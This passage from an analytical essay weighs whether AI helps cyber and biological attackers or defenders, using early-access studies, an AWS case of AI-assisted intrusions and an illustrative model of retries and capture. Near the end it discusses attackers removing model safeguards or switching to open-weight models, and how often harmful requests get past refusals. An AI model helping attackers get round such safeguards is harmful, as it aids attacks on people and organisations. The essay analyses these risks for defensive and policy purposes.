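Anthropic's long-run view is more favourable to defenders. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding other software huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of AI, after a transition that "may be tumultuous", because developers will be able to find and fix flaws before they release new code. This is the best argument for the defenders, since a developer can search its code as often as it likes before attackers see it. Rescorla adds that AI could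 rewrite old programs in safer languages, which would remove whole classes of flaws at once, but it is not yet clear whether large rewrites improve security. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in being optimistic. The fuzzer comparison is also imperfect, because a fuzzer finds flaws but does not plan an attack.

### Evidence from firms with early access

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that could not use it. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published, relative to the Chinese firms. Their own staff found an average of 32 flaws a month, up from about 4. The organisations fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before. The share of published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage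 points, from 1.4%.

Mosk found no change in the number of flaws exploited, so that last result is less good for defenders than it sounds. For example, if firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share exploited is 1.4%. If firms then publish 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.5%, but attackers are doing as well as before. The study is good evidence that publishing more flaws did not give attackers more to exploit, but it does not show that attacks became rarer.

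The study also can't show what happens when both sides have the same model, because attackers did not have Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose the organisations, which included some of the world's largest software makers. Mosk could not see whether users installed the repairs. Smaller organisations may have benefited indirectly. Independent researchers who had worked only on the chosen organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms.

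*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations at the other end of the scale, which it calls "trailing-edge". Woodward and Rogoyski explain that these organisations run old systems on small budgets, so they face better-equipped attackers but can't use AI defences themselves. The furniture maker is probably one of them. AI could therefore favour the defenders of a large software company and the attackers of the furniture maker in the same year.

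*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a contest in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. There was no statistically significant difference between the agents' success at defending and at breaking in, even when a defence counted only if it kept the system running. This shows that attackers don't always have the advantage. But the contest put both sides under the same constraints, and the argument that attackers have the advantage is largely that they face fewer constraints in practice.

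### A model of repeated tries

A simple model shows when each argument is right. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. On each try, an attacker succeeds with chance s. After a failed try, the defender catches the attacker with chance d, which ends the campaign. Otherwise the attacker tries again. A campaign can end only in success or capture, so the chance that it ends in success is

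s / (s + (1 − s)d)

The last column of the table is for an attacker who doesn't know how good the tool is. The tool is equally likely to be useless or to succeed on 4% of tries, so its average success rate per try is still 2%.

| Chance of capture after a failed try | Tool succeeds in 2% of tries | Tool succeeds in 4% of tries | Tool is equally likely to be useless or to succeed in 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
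| 0.1% | 95% | 98% | 49% |
| 5% | 29% | 45% | 23% |

An attacker whose tool fails 98% of the time will almost always succeed eventually if the defender rarely catches failed tries, as in the retry argument. If the defender catches one failed try in 20, the same attacker usually loses.

In the second row, not knowing how good the tool is lowers the attacker's average chance of success from 29% to 23%, because a useless tool reduces the chance to zero, while a tool that is twice as good raises it by only about half. The defender's average risk falls by the same amount, but a defender who has to be ready for the stronger tool must plan for a 45% risk. Suppose ten attackers use the same tool against ten of a company's offices. With the 2% tool, the company can expect about three break-ins. With the uncertain tool, it can expect either none or four to five, and four or five would overwhelm a security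 team that can handle only three at a time. The defender therefore has to spend more on preparation, even though the attacker is less likely to succeed.

Which side uncertainty hurts more depends largely on who can resolve it first. An attacker who can easily try the tool on a practice system will drop it if it is useless and go ahead if it works, with a 45% chance of success. The uncertainty then hurts only the defender, who still doesn't know which tool they will face.

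Uncertainty about d helps the attacker. If d is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, it still averages 5%, but an attacker with the 2% tool succeeds 43% of the time on average, compared with 29% when d is exactly 5%. Uneven monitoring is therefore worse for defenders than uniform monitoring of the same average quality.

Tests of the strongest models say little about the real value of d, because AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders.

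The model leaves out much of what happens in real attacks. Attempts often fail for the same reason, which makes repetition less useful, but attackers can also learn from their failures. An attacker who is caught may return under another name, while defenders may warn one another about the method. The model also leaves out what happens after a break-in, when a defender may notice the intruder and limit the damage.

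### What failure costs different attackers

Whether a low chance of success deters an attacker depends on the cost of failure. Let P be the chance that a campaign succeeds, G the gain from success, and L the loss from capture. On average, the attack is worth making only if

P × G > (1 − P) × L

With the 29% chance of success in the table, an attack is worthwhile only if the gain is at least 2.45 times the loss. If the attacker doesn't know how good the tool is, the chance is 23% and the gain has to be at least 3.4 times the loss. Uncertainty therefore deters some attackers, but not those with almost nothing to lose.

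| Attacker | Cost of failure | Control needed | Evidence that unreliable AI deters them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking criminals | Low if there are other targets | Some, since destroyed data earns no ransom | One case, in which the attacker chose easier targets |
| States that fear escalation | High if the victim retaliates | High | Arguments, but no documented case |
| Groups indifferent to side effects | Low | Low | None |

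The case in the first row comes from AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). In early 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker, probably after money, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker had limited skill and mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest methods. When a target was well protected, the attacker "moved on to softer targets", so the tools' limits protected the stronger organisations but shifted the harm to weaker ones.

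States have more to lose. An agent that makes many tries has many chances to do something provocative. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of causing an incident that could lead to retaliation. With the 2% tool, a campaign against a watchful defender lasts about 14 tries on average and has a 13% chance of causing at least one incident. When capture is rare, success is almost certain, but the campaign lasts about 48 tries on average and the chance of an incident rises to 32%.

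This should make a cautious government hesitate, but Lohn cites no case of a state holding back an agent for this reason, and a state that did so would probably keep it secret. Lohn also gives the WannaCry and NotPetya worms as counterexamples, since fear of retaliation prevented neither. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers responded to Claude's unreliability by having people approve each stage. The unreliability seems to have changed how they used AI but not stopped them from using it.

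Groups that don't care about side effects have little reason to fear an agent that goes too far, and a group that only wants disruption can attack many targets and treat any success as enough. There is no direct evidence on how such groups respond to unreliable AI. Lohn describes terrorist groups as historically unsophisticated at cyberattacks, so even if unreliable AI doesn't deter them, it may still make their attacks fail.

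### Why biological attacks are different

A cyberattacker can often make hundreds of tries and find out within seconds whether each one worked. In laboratory work, each try can take weeks or months, uses up materials, and may fail without showing why. If an attacker has the tool that works 2% of the time and a 0.1% chance of capture after each failure, having time for only eight tries lowers the chance of success from 95% to 15%.

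Better tools also help attackers more when they get few tries. If the success rate per try rose from 2% to 20%, the chance of succeeding at least once would rise from 15% to 83% for an attacker with eight tries, but only from 95% to almost 100% for one with about 150. Biological attackers usually get fewer tries than cyberattackers, so unreliable AI is a more important barrier to biological attacks than to most cyberattacks, and defenders against them have more to lose when AI improves. The 2025 biology trial fits this, because wrong advice from the models spoiled many of the novices' attempts.

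Failure can also hurt the attacker physically. Rescorla notes that some of the laboratory work behind chemical and biological weapons is very dangerous for the people doing it. Even if an attack with a contagious disease succeeds, the disease could spread to the attacker's own family or country. That gives most states and criminals a strong reason to avoid such an attack, but it wouldn't deter every group. Non-state groups have used the nerve agent sarin and have tried to use biological weapons. But sarin isn't contagious, so its use doesn't show that a group would accept the risk of an epidemic.

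Rescorla argues that defences against these weapons must be mostly physical, such as restricting materials and watching for suspicious orders. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, and they can both limit the attacker's number of tries and make capture more likely. An attacker's 15% chance of success should still worry defenders, because nobody can reverse the deaths from an epidemic.

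### Does more reliable AI help attackers too?

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma about future AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Such AI may take control away from humanity if it pursues goals nobody intended, but if it reliably does what its users want, malicious users could take control with its help. They argue that many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, and that today's systems may involve a milder version of the same tradeoff. For example, an agent that always kept to its instructions would be useful to a state that wants to spy without starting a war.

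More reliable tools help attackers most against well-defended targets and in fields such as biology where attackers get few tries. In the table, doubling the success rate per try raises the attacker's overall chance of success by 16 percentage points when the defender is watchful. It adds only 3 points when attackers are rarely caught, because they were already likely to succeed.

Defenders can also gain a lot from more reliable AI, because errors are one reason they are slow to install repairs. Lohn cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024. Suppose an AI tool writes and installs repairs, and 1% of them cause a serious fault. A company that installs 500 a year can expect five such faults, and will probably want people to test every repair first. At 0.1%, it can expect one fault every two years and might let the tool work on its own. Attackers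 would then have less time to use a flaw before it is repaired.

Safeguards can also improve along with reliability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that, in principle, some approaches to alignment need not increase the risk of misuse. A model could, for instance, follow its developer's rules as dependably as its users' instructions, and so refuse to help with attacks. Suppose a model's safeguards let through half of all harmful requests and the model succeeds at 2% of those, so that 1% of all harmful requests succeed. If a new version succeeds at 4% but lets through only a fifth, the overall rate falls to 0.8%, even though the model has become more useful to honest users.

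However, an attacker who can remove the safeguards gets the full 4%. Rescorla considers safeguards on models that run on a company's own computers only modestly effective, and points out that sophisticated users can switch to open-weight models. A developer can therefore make its own model both more reliable and harder to misuse, but this limits attackers only until an open-weight model catches up.
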